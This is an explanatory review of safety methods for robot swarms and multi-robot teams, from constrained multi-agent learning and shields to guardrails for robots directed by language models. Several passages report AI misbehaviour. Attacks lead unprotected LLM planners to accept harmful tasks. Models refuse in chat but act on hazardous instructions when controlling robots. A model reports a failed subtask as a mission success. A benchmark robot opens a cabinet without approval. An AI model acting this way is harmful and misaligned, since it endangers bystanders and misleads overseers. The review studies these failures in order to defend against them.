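A real swarm that starts evenly split between X and Y ends up agreeing on one of them. Random copying makes the numbers drift, and once all the robots happen to agree, none of them can meet a robot with a different view. Half of all runs end at X and half at Y. The equation predicts that the swarm stays evenly split, which is correct for the average over many runs but not for how any single run ends.

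Larger swarms take longer to break an even split. Ten robots agree after about six seconds on average, while a thousand take more than eleven minutes. A designer who tests the equation against a large swarm for five minutes might conclude that the split is permanent. Simulating each robot separately would reveal the drift if the runs are long enough. Formal checking can sometimes cover every possible run of a small swarm.

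### Whether swarms need governance of their own

In most engineering, Winfield and colleagues argue, an emergent effect is a bug that someone has to fix. A swarm's useful behaviour is itself emergent, so its designers cannot simply try to eliminate emergence. The robots also make their own decisions and may be very numerous, which makes them hard for people to oversee. The team therefore proposes a form of governance that covers a swarm's whole life:

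- Before any design work, engineers present the idea to the people it would affect, who can reject it.
- A group of engineers and affected people assesses the risks, following the British standard BS 8611. This covers psychological, social and environmental harm as well as physical harm, and considers both the single robot and the swarm.
- The designers test the swarm in simulation and with real robots, and the group then reviews the risks again.
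- Once the swarm is in use, its operators record what the robots do. A governance board can order changes, and supervises the swarm most closely during a probationary period and after serious accidents.

One of the team's worked examples is an imaginary swarm of courier robots owned by a neighbourhood. The team warns that the robots could gather on roads or in front of hospital entrances, and recommends control rules that prevent crowding. Coco's delivery robots similarly blocked the pavement in Chicago in 2026, although nothing suggests that Coco designed them as a swarm. Assessing the risks of each robot separately could easily miss this problem, because one small robot on a pavement is not much of an obstacle.

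Altmann and colleagues treat harmful emergence as an ordinary engineering problem, using the terms of ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. A designer has to translate a goal for the whole system into a separate goal for each agent, and the separate goals don't fully capture the original. That gap is the fault, and the harmful group effect is the resulting failure. The remedy is to test the agents together, find the gap and adjust what each agent aims for or observes.

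The problem appears in tests with two agents on a small grid. In one test, the agents reach a doorway at the same moment and block each other, because neither agent's goal takes the other into account. In another, the agents are supposed to share the work of collecting coins, but one can trail behind the other and collect nothing. Both failures occurred with agents that plan their routes and with agents that learn by trial and error.

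This account fits traffic waves well. The rule "do not hit the car in front" omits a requirement that matters to the group, which is not to amplify that car's changes of speed. A carmaker can implement and test this requirement like any other, without consulting a governance board.

Winfield and colleagues accept much of this view. They write that existing design methods apply equally to swarms and that the risk assessment process is the same, with an extra layer for the swarm as a whole. They build on ten questions from earlier work on swarm safety. Seven of these concern the whole swarm, but all ten fit into ethical categories that already exist for other kinds of AI.

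The extra layer still seems worth having. Safety engineers often trace an accident to a part that did not meet its specification. But in the swarm that chooses between two sites, every robot can follow its rule and the swarm can still end up at the wrong one, so an investigator who examines the robots one by one will find nothing wrong. Investigators need records of the whole group, and designers need to state in advance how often a bad outcome is acceptable. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a broken part, but someone still has to think of the group-level requirement before anyone can test it. A review that includes people who live near the robots may help with that, though Winfield and colleagues admit that such assessments are subjective and can miss risks.

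There is less reason to reserve this layer for swarms. Driverless taxis, delivery robots and cars with cruise control also produce group effects, and their makers may be less likely to look for these effects because they did not set out to design a group. There is also little evidence yet that either approach works in practice. The case studies by Winfield and colleagues are fictional, and a grid with two agents is much simpler than a city street.

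A governance board also needs an operator it can instruct. It could order a courier company to change the rule its robots follow. The cars on a motorway belong to thousands of people and come from many manufacturers, so no single operator could carry out such an order.

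## Control policies trained in groups

When designers can't work out by hand which individual rules will produce good joint behaviour, they can let the robots learn the rules. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. It adjusts its policy, the rule that turns sensor readings into actions, to collect as much reward as possible over time. A delivery robot might gain 100 points for arriving, lose 1 for every move and lose 30 for a collision. The policy is often a neural network. Learning takes at least thousands of attempts, and the early ones are close to random, so training usually happens in a simulator.

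### What changes when robots learn together

For a robot that learns alone, an action has the same effects, on average, throughout training. When several robots learn together, those effects change as the other robots change their policies. Suppose the two robots at the doorway, A and B, receive a penalty of 1 for waiting and 1,000 for a collision. At first both act at random, so the average penalty for going is 500, and both learn to yield. Now neither robot meets one that goes, so going carries no penalty and both learn to go. They collide, and if they learn at the same pace, the cycle starts again. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, point out that such changes violate an assumption behind the proofs that a single learner converges.

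It is also hard to work out which robot deserves credit or blame for a shared result. Suppose five robots all lose 30 points whenever any two collide. If robots 1 and 2 collide, robots 3, 4 and 5 lose points too, although their actions were fine. One remedy is to estimate how much the team's score would have changed if one robot had acted differently and the others had not. For robot 3, the change is zero. Safety limits raise a similar difficulty, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes splitting a group limit into limits for each robot as a hard problem.

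A simulator helps with both problems because the training program has access to every robot's state and actions. Many methods use this information in training but produce policies that need only each robot's own sensor readings.

### Limits on expected cost

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to raise the penalty for them. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues tried this with two simulated agents on four small grid maps. When each agent learned without taking the other into account, a higher penalty did not guarantee that collisions would stop, and the agents took longer to reach their targets. On two of the maps, they stopped trying to reach them.

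Constrained training replaces the fixed penalty with a limit. If *J*(π) is the expected total reward of the joint policy π, *J*_C(π) is its expected total cost, such as the number of collisions per trip, and *d* is the limit, the task is to

maximise *J*(π) subject to *J*_C(π) ≤ *d*.

The Lagrangian combines the two:

*L*(π, *λ*) = *J*(π) − *λ*(*J*_C(π) − *d*), with *λ* ≥ 0.

The program changes π to make *L* larger and *λ* to make it smaller. After each batch of trips, it updates *λ* to

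max(0, *λ* + *η*(*J*_C(π) − *d*)),

where *η* is a small step size. The number *λ* is therefore a penalty that rises while the robots exceed the limit and falls while they are below it.

This limits only the average. With *d* = 0.01, a fleet that makes 1,000 trips a day can have ten collisions a day and still comply, even if all ten happen in the same hour. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the long-run average cost meets the limit if *λ* grows slowly enough, but notes that this does not bound the number of episodes with violations. The cost may also be averaged across the team, as in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In a team of ten, one robot could have ten times the permitted collisions if the other nine had none. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026)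 uses a stricter measure in its tests, counting an episode as unsafe if it contains even one violation.

In theory, setting *d* to zero would close this gap, because costs cannot be negative and their average is therefore zero only if violations practically never happen. But the measured cost can then never be below the limit, so *λ* can rise but never fall. *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) cites several earlier studies in which training with a limit of zero was unstable and produced poor policies.

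*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) presents two methods of constrained training. One, MAPPO-Lagrangian, uses a multiplier like *λ*. In the other, MACPO, the agents update their policies one at a time, each allowing for the changes made before it. The changes are small, so no agent's surroundings shift much at once. The team proves that an idealised version improves the reward and respects the limits at every update. The practical version relies on approximations, so it can produce a policy that breaks a limit and then have to correct it.

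Each agent in the team's tests controlled some of the joints of a single simulated machine, rather than a separate robot. The machines included a four-legged walker and a pair of arms putting a peg into a hole, and the agents had to work together to keep them away from unsafe areas. Both methods brought the cost to zero or nearly zero. IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO, which maximise reward alone, broke the limits by a wide margin, although no method earned more reward than HAPPO on any task. The results are average costs, so they do not show what share of episodes were safe.

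Zhang and colleagues later noticed that the published code for MAPPO-Lagrangian updates *λ* with a step size of 10⁻⁷. With so small a step, *λ* hardly changes, and the method behaves much like one with a fixed penalty. When they raised the step size to 0.1, both cost and safety fluctuated sharply during training.

### Shields that block unsafe joint actions

A shield checks the robots' chosen actions before they take effect and replaces unsafe ones. It works during training as well as afterwards, so robots don't have to collide to learn. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues compute it in advance by treating safety as a game that the shield must never lose. In outline, the computation goes as follows:

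1. The designer supplies a safety rule, such as "no two robots in the same cell", and a rough model of how joint actions move the robots.
2. The program marks every joint state that breaks the rule as bad.
3. It also marks any state from which no joint action is certain to avoid the bad ones.
4. It repeats step 3 until there is nothing more to mark. From any state that remains, the robots can stay safe for ever.
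5. In use, the shield passes a joint action if it leads only to unmarked states. Otherwise, it substitutes one that does, changing as few robots' actions as possible.

In the team's example, two robots are in neighbouring cells of a six-cell corridor. The left one stays while the right one tries to move left. The shield makes the right one stay too and gives it a penalty of 1, so that it learns not to try again. These robots can stop instantly, so step 3 adds nothing. If they needed a whole step to stop, step 3 would mark the state as bad when two robots in neighbouring cells were driving towards each other, even though they had not yet collided.

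The computation covers every combination of a joint state and a joint action. On a 10 by 10 grid with five possible actions per robot, the number of combinations grows with the number of robots as follows.

| Robots | Arrangements | Joint actions | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,900 | 25 | 247,500 |
| 3 | 970,200 | 125 | 121 million |
| 4 | 94 million | 625 | 59 billion |

*Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025), which concerns single agents, reports that traditional methods often fail beyond 10,000 states. Two robots on this grid would be just within that limit. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a single shield for more than two agents on their grid maps.

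They therefore also built factored shields, each of which guards one block of the map and whichever robots are in it. A robot can cross a border only if the shields on both sides allow it, and otherwise stays where it is. On the four grid maps, pairs of agents that used a learning method designed to handle conflicts still collided occasionally without a shield, but never with either kind of shield. In two larger tests, four agents crossed paths or swapped sides. Over 20,000 training episodes without shields, they had about 207 collisions in the first test and 14,419 in the second. With shields they had none, though they earned less reward in the second test.

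The guarantee depends on the designer's model of the robots' movements. All these tests took place in simulation, where the model was correct.

Dividing a shield among robots can also forbid too much. At the doorway, going is safe only if the other robot yields. If each robot's shield has to be safe whatever the other robot does, neither is ever allowed to go. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with contracts, in which each robot commits to a rule. If robot B's rule is always to yield, robot A's shield can let A go. Before training, a program checks that the rules in a contract together guarantee the whole group's safety and that the robots can follow them. During training, another program tries out the approved contracts and favours those that bring the team the most reward.

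In one of the team's six test environments, two robots hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back. Without a contract, the runner's shield has to allow for the other two stepping off, so it never lets the runner enter a doorway. Under a contract, the other two stay on the plates until the runner reaches its goal.

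In three of the six environments, no separate shields exist for the original safety rule. In the other three, contracts earned more reward than separate shields and nearly as much as a method that controls all the agents centrally. The search covered up to 12,001 contracts and approved up to 390. All the teams were simulated and small, with three robots in the pressure-plate test and two in the standard warehouse test.

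### Barrier functions learned over a graph

A barrier function is hard to design by hand for robots with complicated motion and limited motors. In *GCBF+*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) train a neural network to compute one instead. They treat the group as a graph, in which each robot is a point linked to every robot and obstacle within its sensing range. For each robot, the network turns every link into a set of numbers, then takes a weighted sum of these sets. A sum can have any number of terms, so the same network works for two neighbours or ten. The weights should shrink to zero at the edge of the sensing range, so that the result doesn't jump when a neighbour comes into range.

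Training uses eight simulated robots. The program follows each robot for a number of steps, 32 in most tests, and labels a state safe if no collision occurs during that time. The barrier network learns to separate safe states from collisions and to satisfy the usual limit on how fast a barrier function may fall. A second network, the policy, learns to satisfy that limit while staying close to a simple controller that steers toward the goal. Training takes about three hours on a desktop computer with a graphics card. Each robot then runs its own copy of the policy.

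The team tested the policy with up to 1,024 simulated robots of five types. The safety rate, which is the share of robots that never collide, stayed above 80% with more than 1,000 robots. That is high for a policy trained with eight, but a rate of 80% would still allow about 200 of 1,024 robots to collide in roughly two minutes of simulated time.

Crowding seems to matter more than the number of robots. The test with increasing numbers of robots kept the space the same size, so 1,024 robots were 8 to 32 times as densely packed as in training. In a separate test with more space, the density was at most twice that in training, and more than 98% of 1,024 robots reached their goals without a collision, even with 128 obstacles.

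Among the comparison methods, a central controller with hand-written barrier functions needed too much computation to handle more than 32 robots. A cautious decentralised version was about as safe as the learned policy, but far fewer robots reached their goals. InforMARL, a reinforcement learning method with a collision penalty, got nearly all the robots to their goals but had more collisions. The learned policy also got fewer robots to their goals as crowding increased, because it relies on the simple controller to move them there, and that controller cannot resolve deadlocks.

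The 2025 method by Zhang and colleagues, DGPPO, needs neither that controller nor equations for how the robots move. If *h* is a robot's safety margin, which is negative in a collision, the method learns to predict

*V* = the lowest value that *h* will ever reach if all the robots keep to their current policies.

One step later, the prediction covers one fewer moment, so its lowest value cannot have fallen. *V* therefore satisfies the barrier condition, and the robot is safe as long as *V* is not negative. Training improves the task result in states where the policy satisfies the condition and reduces the violation in all other states.

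DGPPO had a safety rate close to 100% in seven simulated tasks with three agents each, using the same settings for all of them. MAPPO-Lagrangian and methods with collision penalties tended to favour either safety or the task, depending on their settings. DGPPO's results were similar with five and seven agents in one task. The team acknowledges that the guarantee requires the condition to hold in every state, which is hard to achieve through learning.

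Other recent work aims to remove the safety filter after training. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains three simulated robots with a filter, then tests the policy without it, including in unfamiliar layouts and on hardware.

### Unfamiliar partners

Robots that train together can develop conventions that robots trained separately don't share. Suppose one company's robots learn that the robot on the left goes first through a doorway, and another's learn that the robot on the right does. Each company's robots coordinate well among themselves. In a mixed pair, both robots go and collide if the one on the left comes from the first company, and both wait if it comes from the second.

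The graph method has the same weakness. Its policy satisfies the barrier condition during operation only if all the other robots run that policy too. In one hardware test, drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved at random among them. This is encouraging, but a single obstacle is much easier to avoid than another company's fleet.

Training each robot with many different partners often fails to produce policies that work reliably with new ones, according to Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*. This is partly because neural networks often behave unpredictably on inputs unlike those in training, as *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) notes. That paper's method infers what a partner intends and picks the policy that suits the most similar group of partners from training.

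*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) describes a helper that must carry an object with a partner whose physical limits it doesn't know. It watches the partner, estimates the limits, and plans around them. The table compares the helper's success on new tasks with that of a planner that knows the limits exactly.

| Setting | Estimated limits | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Rod on a flat surface | 92.6% | 96.3% |
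| Two fixed robot arms | 85.2% | 88.9% |
| Two mobile robot arms | 63.0% | 70.4% |

A policy that only imitated earlier demonstrations failed on all three. Most of the failures with mobile arms probably had causes other than the unfamiliar partner, because perfect knowledge of the partner's limits would have raised success by only about seven percentage points.

In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents whose unfamiliar partners, including people, were sometimes out of view. Their method scored highest on average of the methods compared, but the benchmarks were simulated games, where a mistake loses points but can't injure anyone.

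In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones against a league of learned opponents. The drones beat a champion-level human pilot in races with several competitors, at more than 22 m/s, and had half as many collisions as drones trained alone. The team concludes that robots will learn to share space safely through demanding interaction rather than isolated safety constraints. The experiment supports training in groups, but halving collisions is not enough for drones that fly above a street, so constraints still seem necessary there.

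### From the simulator to real robots

Simulators get many details slightly wrong, such as friction, delays and sensor noise. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) warns that a policy may therefore fail on a real robot and endanger people nearby. Groups add effects that a simulator of a single robot can leave out, such as the downward airflow from one drone disturbing another below it.

Engineers can randomly vary the simulator's settings during training so that the policy learns to cope with a range of conditions, or they can measure the real robot and adjust the simulator to match. *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025) cites successful transfers of teamwork to robot footballers, but notes that moving a complete policy onto real robots generally requires a very accurate simulator.

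Most of the evidence for safe learning in groups still comes from simulation. Gu, ElSayed-Aly, Adalat and their colleagues report no tests on physical robots, and neither does the DGPPO paper. The *GCBF+* team flew up to eight Crazyflies, small indoor drones. In 32 trials, six drones swapped places without a collision, and in eight more trials they also avoided large fixed obstacles.

Base stations around the room provided the drones' positions, a laptop ran the policy for all of them, and the program simulated the obstacle sensors they lacked. The tests therefore show that the policy can fly physical drones, but not that drones can run it with their own sensors and computers. Thirty-two trials are also too few to establish a low collision rate. Even if 9% of flights ended in a collision, there would be about a one in twenty chance of 32 flights in a row without one.

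## Robot teams directed by language models, and checks on them at run time

A path planner needs a destination for each robot, and training a policy requires a reward defined in advance. A person in charge of several robots often has only a mission, such as "look for storm damage". A large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, can turn that mission into specific jobs. In most such systems, the model picks from a list of skills the robots already have, such as going to a place or inspecting an object, and ordinary control software carries out the movements and avoids collisions.

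### From a mission to a division of work

Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Robot Collaboration in Unstructured Environments with Grounded Generative Intelligence*, describe SPINE-HT, a system that directs up to four robots outdoors. In one mission, the user writes: "There was a storm. Establish communications and survey for damage." The team consists of a drone that maps the area from above, a fast four-legged Spot, a rugged wheeled Husky and a small Jackal with a strong radio. SPINE-HT then goes through these steps:

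1. The language model receives the mission, a description of each robot, the list of skills and a map in text form, which lists places, objects and the routes between them.
2. It breaks the mission into subtasks and states which of them have to wait for others. A robot can't inspect damage that nobody has found yet, but two robots can search different areas at once.
3. A conventional program checks every subtask against the map. For an inspection, the object has to be visible and reachable. If it isn't, the program returns an error message and the model tries again, up to a fixed number of times.
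4. Another program assigns the subtasks that are ready to start.
5. The robots report what they found and whether each subtask succeeded, and the model revises the remaining subtasks.

The fourth step is an optimisation problem. If C_rt is the distance robot *r* would have to travel for subtask *t*, and X_rt is 1 if the robot gets that subtask and 0 if not, the program minimises

Σ C_rt X_rt,

where every robot gets exactly one subtask and no subtask goes to more than one robot. A robot with nothing suitable to do gets an "idle" subtask, and subtasks left over wait for the next round. A robot that lacks the necessary ability gets a cost of 1,000. Suppose one robot has to go to a gate and another has to inspect a barrel. Spot is 10 m from the gate and 50 m from the barrel, and Husky, which has no camera, is 30 m from the gate. Sending Spot to the gate would cost 10 + 1,000, while sending it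 to the barrel costs 50 + 30, so Husky gets the gate. When the team let the language model assign the robots itself, it ignored distances, and the share of well-assigned subtasks fell from 90% to 80%.

### How well it works

In 24 simulated missions, SPINE-HT succeeded 75% to 100% of the time, depending on the mission type. COHERENT, an earlier system that uses additional language models to check its plans, succeeded 37.5% to 50% of the time. The researchers then ran 16 missions with two to four real robots in an office park that stayed in normal use. Fourteen succeeded (87.5%), but with so few missions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 98%. When the researchers ran six missions without feedback from the robots, the system failed all of them.

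Ravichandran and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In one, the model generated a destination that didn't exist. The checking program caught the mistake, but the model never produced a workable alternative, so the mission ended. In the other, a robot reported that it had not completed a subtask, but the model misinterpreted the report and classed the mission as a success. This failure is more worrying because a user might believe that robots had searched an area when they hadn't. The program in step 3 can't detect it because it checks only whether a subtask is possible. The researchers regard checking whether the subtasks serve the mission as an open problem.

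A newer system has similar results on a simpler task. *CoPlanVLM* (2026) uses a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, to plan paths for two small wheeled robots from an overhead picture. It succeeded in 15 of 18 runs on real robots. In the other three, the model missed an obstacle or left part of the area uncovered. All three mistakes were visible in the plan before the robots moved, so a check at that point could have caught them. Both systems used models from 2024 or 2025, and newer models may well do better.

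Language models are also poorly suited to coordination that depends on timing. In *Prompting Robot Teams with Natural Language* (2025), two simulated scouts had to find targets for two carriers to transport together. A language model that issued new commands every 20 time steps sent the scouts to sensible places, but it could not keep the carriers synchronized and never completed the task, even when allowed more time.

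### New sources of unpredictability

A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different plans. Operators can reduce the randomness, but a small change in the wording or the map may still change the plan. Replacing the model can have a larger effect. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) scored models on how often their plans for robots took safety into account. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 81.4%, while the later GPT-5.1 scored 54.5%, although OpenAI has disclosed the same kind of safety training for both. A supplier's model update could therefore make a fleet's plans less cautious.

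Models also misread scenes, or fail to act on what they have recognised. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tests them in 91 hazardous household scenes, such as a microwave with a cat in the path of its door. When asked directly, ten of twelve models judged more than 87% of the instructions risky. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, only two refused in more than 70% of cases. They caused the most harm when the danger was visible in the image but absent from the instruction, and in about half of the harmful cases they never mentioned the hazard or the victim. A model's answers in chat are therefore a poor guide to how a robot under its control will behave. *SayDo* (2026), another benchmark, cites a similar finding that models refused instructions in chat but followed them in a robot's control loop.

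*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, traces how a misclassified object leads to faulty reasoning, then to an unsafe plan and a dangerous action. In a team that shares a map, one robot's mistake can also endanger the others. Suppose a drone labels a flooded road as dry on the map. The language model sends Husky down the road and Jackal after it to relay messages. Both subtasks pass the feasibility check because the checking program uses the same map.

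Finally, instructions can come from unauthorised people, or from people who word them to get round a model's safety training. Filtering the text for harmful language is not enough. As Feng and colleagues point out, a harmlessly worded instruction can still lead to a dangerous movement, and a text filter doesn't check whether an action is physically safe.

### Turning written rules into logic

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which checks a language model's plan before the robot acts on it. The designer writes a few general rules. The tests used three: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid potentially hazardous areas.

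A second language model applies these rules to the robot's current map. It never receives the user's instructions, so nobody can talk it out of the rules that way. Its output is a set of formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. If the map shows that region 7 is a building site, the rule about hazardous areas could become

G ¬goto(region_7),

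where G means "at every step" and ¬ means "not". RoboGuard joins the formulas with "and", so a plan has to satisfy all of them. An ordinary program then goes through the proposed plan step by step. A plan that visits regions 5 and 6 passes. If it continues to region 7, the program rejects it and substitutes behaviour that satisfies the formulas.

RoboGuard's second stage provably always returns a plan that satisfies the formulas, whatever the first model proposed, but the proof does not establish that the formulas are the right ones. RoboGuard's failures happened because the second model left out a constraint, for example one that required it to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool.

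The tests covered seven harmful behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit, each in ten wordings and three kinds of surroundings. Under the most effective attack, the unprotected planner accepted 92.3% of the harmful tasks. RoboGuard reduced this to 2.3%, or 5.2% when the attacker had full access to the guardrail's internal state. It blocked none of the safe tasks. On a real Jackal robot, it stopped all the harmful plans.

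The second model's output also varies. In one set of tests, 4.3% of attacks succeeded at both the low and the higher randomness settings when the model had to reason step by step before writing the formulas. Without that reasoning, 12.8% succeeded at the low setting and 25.7% at the higher one.

### Governing an action from proposal to recovery

A plan that is safe at the start can become unsafe while the robot carries it out. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a governance layer, a separate program between the planner and the robot that runs throughout the task. The planner can only make requests, and only the layer can send commands to the motors. Each skill comes with a data sheet that lists its preconditions, required permissions and risk level, how to undo it, and where the robot may use it.

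Suppose a mobile robot with an arm has to fetch a part from a workshop that it shares with people. The layer handles the grasp as follows:

1. **Admission.** The layer checks whether the skill exists, whether the robot has permission to use it and whether it is allowed in this workshop. It can accept, reject or postpone the request, or refer it to a person.
2. **Policy check.** It then compares the details of the request with limits on force, speed, location and number of attempts. Besides allowing or denying the grasp, it can change it. Here it lowers the speed and force because people are nearby.
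3. **Monitoring.** While the arm moves, a program called the watcher follows its force and speed, its progress, the number of retries and any changes in the surroundings.
4. **Intervention.** A person walks up to the arm. The watcher reports this, and the layer pauses the grasp and asks a supervisor what to do. In other cases it can stop the action altogether or return the robot to an earlier safe state.
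5. **Recovery.** Once the person has left, the grasp resumes. If the part starts to slip, the layer calls a routine that repositions it safely. It can also allow a limited number of retries, ask for a new plan or hand control to a person.
6. **Record.** The layer logs the request, every decision and the outcome.

The operator decides how much control people have. People may have to approve every action or only those that the layer refers to them, and they may be able to interrupt or take over at any time. These arrangements all depend on people having time to respond, which is a separate problem when one person supervises many robots.

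The rules depend on a profile of the surroundings, so the operator can tighten them for a shared workshop without changing the planner. If the layer crashes, the robot stops. That is cautious for one robot, but if a whole fleet used the same layer, a single crash could stop all of them.

The team tested the layer only in simulation, with one arm on a mobile base. The table shows averages over 1,000 trials per method.

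| Method | Unauthorised actions blocked | Violations detected during an action | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules, checked in advance | 59.5% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Safety checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 58.0% |
| RoboGuard-style guardrail | 96.2% | 0% | 38.3% |
| Full governance layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 90.7% |

The measured detection rate of 61.3% mostly reproduces an assumption made by Qin and colleagues. They gave the watcher a fixed chance of noticing each violation, which ranged from 30% to 90% depending on the profile and averaged 60%. They acknowledge the link, and when they varied this setting from 0 to 1, the detection rate rose from 0% to 96.4%. But they did not measure how many false alarms a more sensitive watcher would cause, which an operator would need to know to choose a setting.

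They also report that the layer reduced unsafe continuation, in which the robot carries on despite a violation, from 100% to 22.2%. But the rate fell to 79.6% even when the watcher's sensitivity was zero and it detected nothing, so about 20 percentage points of the improvement came from something other than detection.

The watcher was worst at detecting people who came too close. It detected 24.8% of these cases because it was designed to check for people only in the profile for shared spaces, which applied to about a quarter of the trials. This is reasonable in a closed test area, but on a real floor a visitor can walk in while the robot is still using the wrong profile.

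The test of human approval has a similar limit. The layer blocked every risky request that lacked approval, but the test used a random number in place of a supervisor's decision, so it doesn't show whether people would judge the requests well.

The comparison with RoboGuard is also somewhat unfair. Qin and colleagues wrote their own version of it, which checks a plan only once. In the original experiments, RoboGuard kept running during the task. When someone told the real robot to find and hit a person, RoboGuard let it explore because the map didn't yet show anyone. Once the robot had found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint and blocked the approach. It can therefore respond to new information on the map, though it doesn't monitor grip force or organise a recovery.

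Some designs rule out automatic recovery. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a program tests conditions before and after each action. After any violation it rejects all further actions, and the planner cannot override the stop. However, a robot stopped this way in a narrow aisle also blocks the robots behind it. *LLM-Based Generalizable Hierarchical Task Planning and Execution for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2025) describes recovery within a team, in which a language model gives a failed robot's work to others, but it leaves open what to do when no robot can finish the job.

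### A benchmark for governance

Most robot benchmarks count completed tasks, which can hide how a robot completed them. The benchmark paper *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen robot that has to bring a mug. The mug is not in view, and the robot needs a supervisor's approval to open the cabinet. Robots A and B both deliver the mug, but A opens the cabinet without approval, while B asks and waits 1.2 seconds for approval before opening it.

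The benchmark covers seven things:

- using only permitted skills
- staying within the rules when sensors or connections deteriorate
- recovering safely from failures
- applying the right rules in a new setting
- coping with software upgrades
- responding to human intervention
- keeping a complete record.

It combines them into four scores between 0 and 1, for permissions, recovery, change and accountability, and averages these into an overall GovScore. The permission score, for example, is the average of three parts. One of Robot A's four skill calls was unauthorised, which gives 0.75 for the first part. Robot A gets 0 for the second because it bypassed a block, and 1 for the third because it did not exceed its authority in other ways. Its permission score is therefore 0.58, and Robot B's is 1.

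The team ran 125 simulated household scenarios, in which they tightened permissions, degraded sensors, caused faults, upgraded skills or had a supervisor intervene. They compared four planners: one with a governance filter, one that chose actions it could probably carry out, one that wrote its own control code and one designed only to complete the task.

| Planner | Permissions | Recovery | Change | Accountability | GovScore | Tasks completed |
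|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With governance filter | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 69.6% |
| Chooses feasible actions | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 89.6% |
| Writes its own code | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 88.0% |
| Task completion only | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 89.6% |

The three planners without a filter completed almost the same share of tasks but differed clearly in how they did it. The governed planner's completion rate was about 20 percentage points lower. The gap was largest in the scenarios with a supervisor, where the governed planner completed 52% of tasks and the others completed 92% to 100%. The supervisor presumably wanted some of those tasks left unfinished, because a robot that obeys an order to stop can't finish its task.

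The governed planner's win is unsurprising, since its filter has a part for almost everything the benchmark scores. The planner that chooses feasible actions had no rules about permissions, but it avoided most forbidden skills because they were also unfamiliar to it. The recovery score was nearly perfect for all four planners, so a quarter of the GovScore did not distinguish between them. Qin and colleagues concede this, and also that nobody has shown that a high GovScore means fewer incidents in practice.

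Each scenario involved one robot. The benchmark also defines a fleet track, which would test whether robots can delegate work, help one another recover and run different software versions side by side, but this track has not been run.

### Gaps in the rules, and robots checked one at a time

All these checks cover only what someone has written down or what a model infers from it, which is the main objection to them. A rule against entering building sites doesn't help if the map doesn't show the site. Even a mathematical proof leaves this gap. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) describes a monitor for robots that work beside people, with machine-checked proofs that it never lets an unsafe action continue and intervenes no more than necessary. "Unsafe" here means whatever its risk assessment classifies as unsafe. The monitor has not yet run on a physical robot.

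*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that a robot able to do many kinds of work needs a guardrail that can judge safety across the same range. RoboGuard partly does this, because its second model can apply the rule "do not harm anyone" to objects that its designer never listed. But such a guardrail shares some of the planner's weaknesses, as the hammer example shows.

Another approach is to combine several kinds of check, so that one catches what another misses. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which one language model plans, a second adds safety steps and a third evaluates the result. It also describes systems that calculate which positions a robot could reach and reject plans that could take it outside a safe area. Mathematical safety filters can run at a lower level in any of these systems.

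But every additional check can block harmless plans. If five independent checks each reject 5% of good plans, together they reject about 23%. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) describes a more serious failure. A child comes near a household robot that is carrying something hot. A rule against hot objects near children rejects the robot's plan, and the robot freezes while still holding the object. The paper proposes designing the checks together, so that a check that rejects a plan takes into account what the robot can safely do next.

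Checking each robot's request separately can also miss conflicts between robots. At the doorway, such a check would approve "go through the door" for both robots, because the action is permissible for either one. Qin and colleagues say that their framework covers a single agent, and they leave the sharing of space and equipment between robots to later work.

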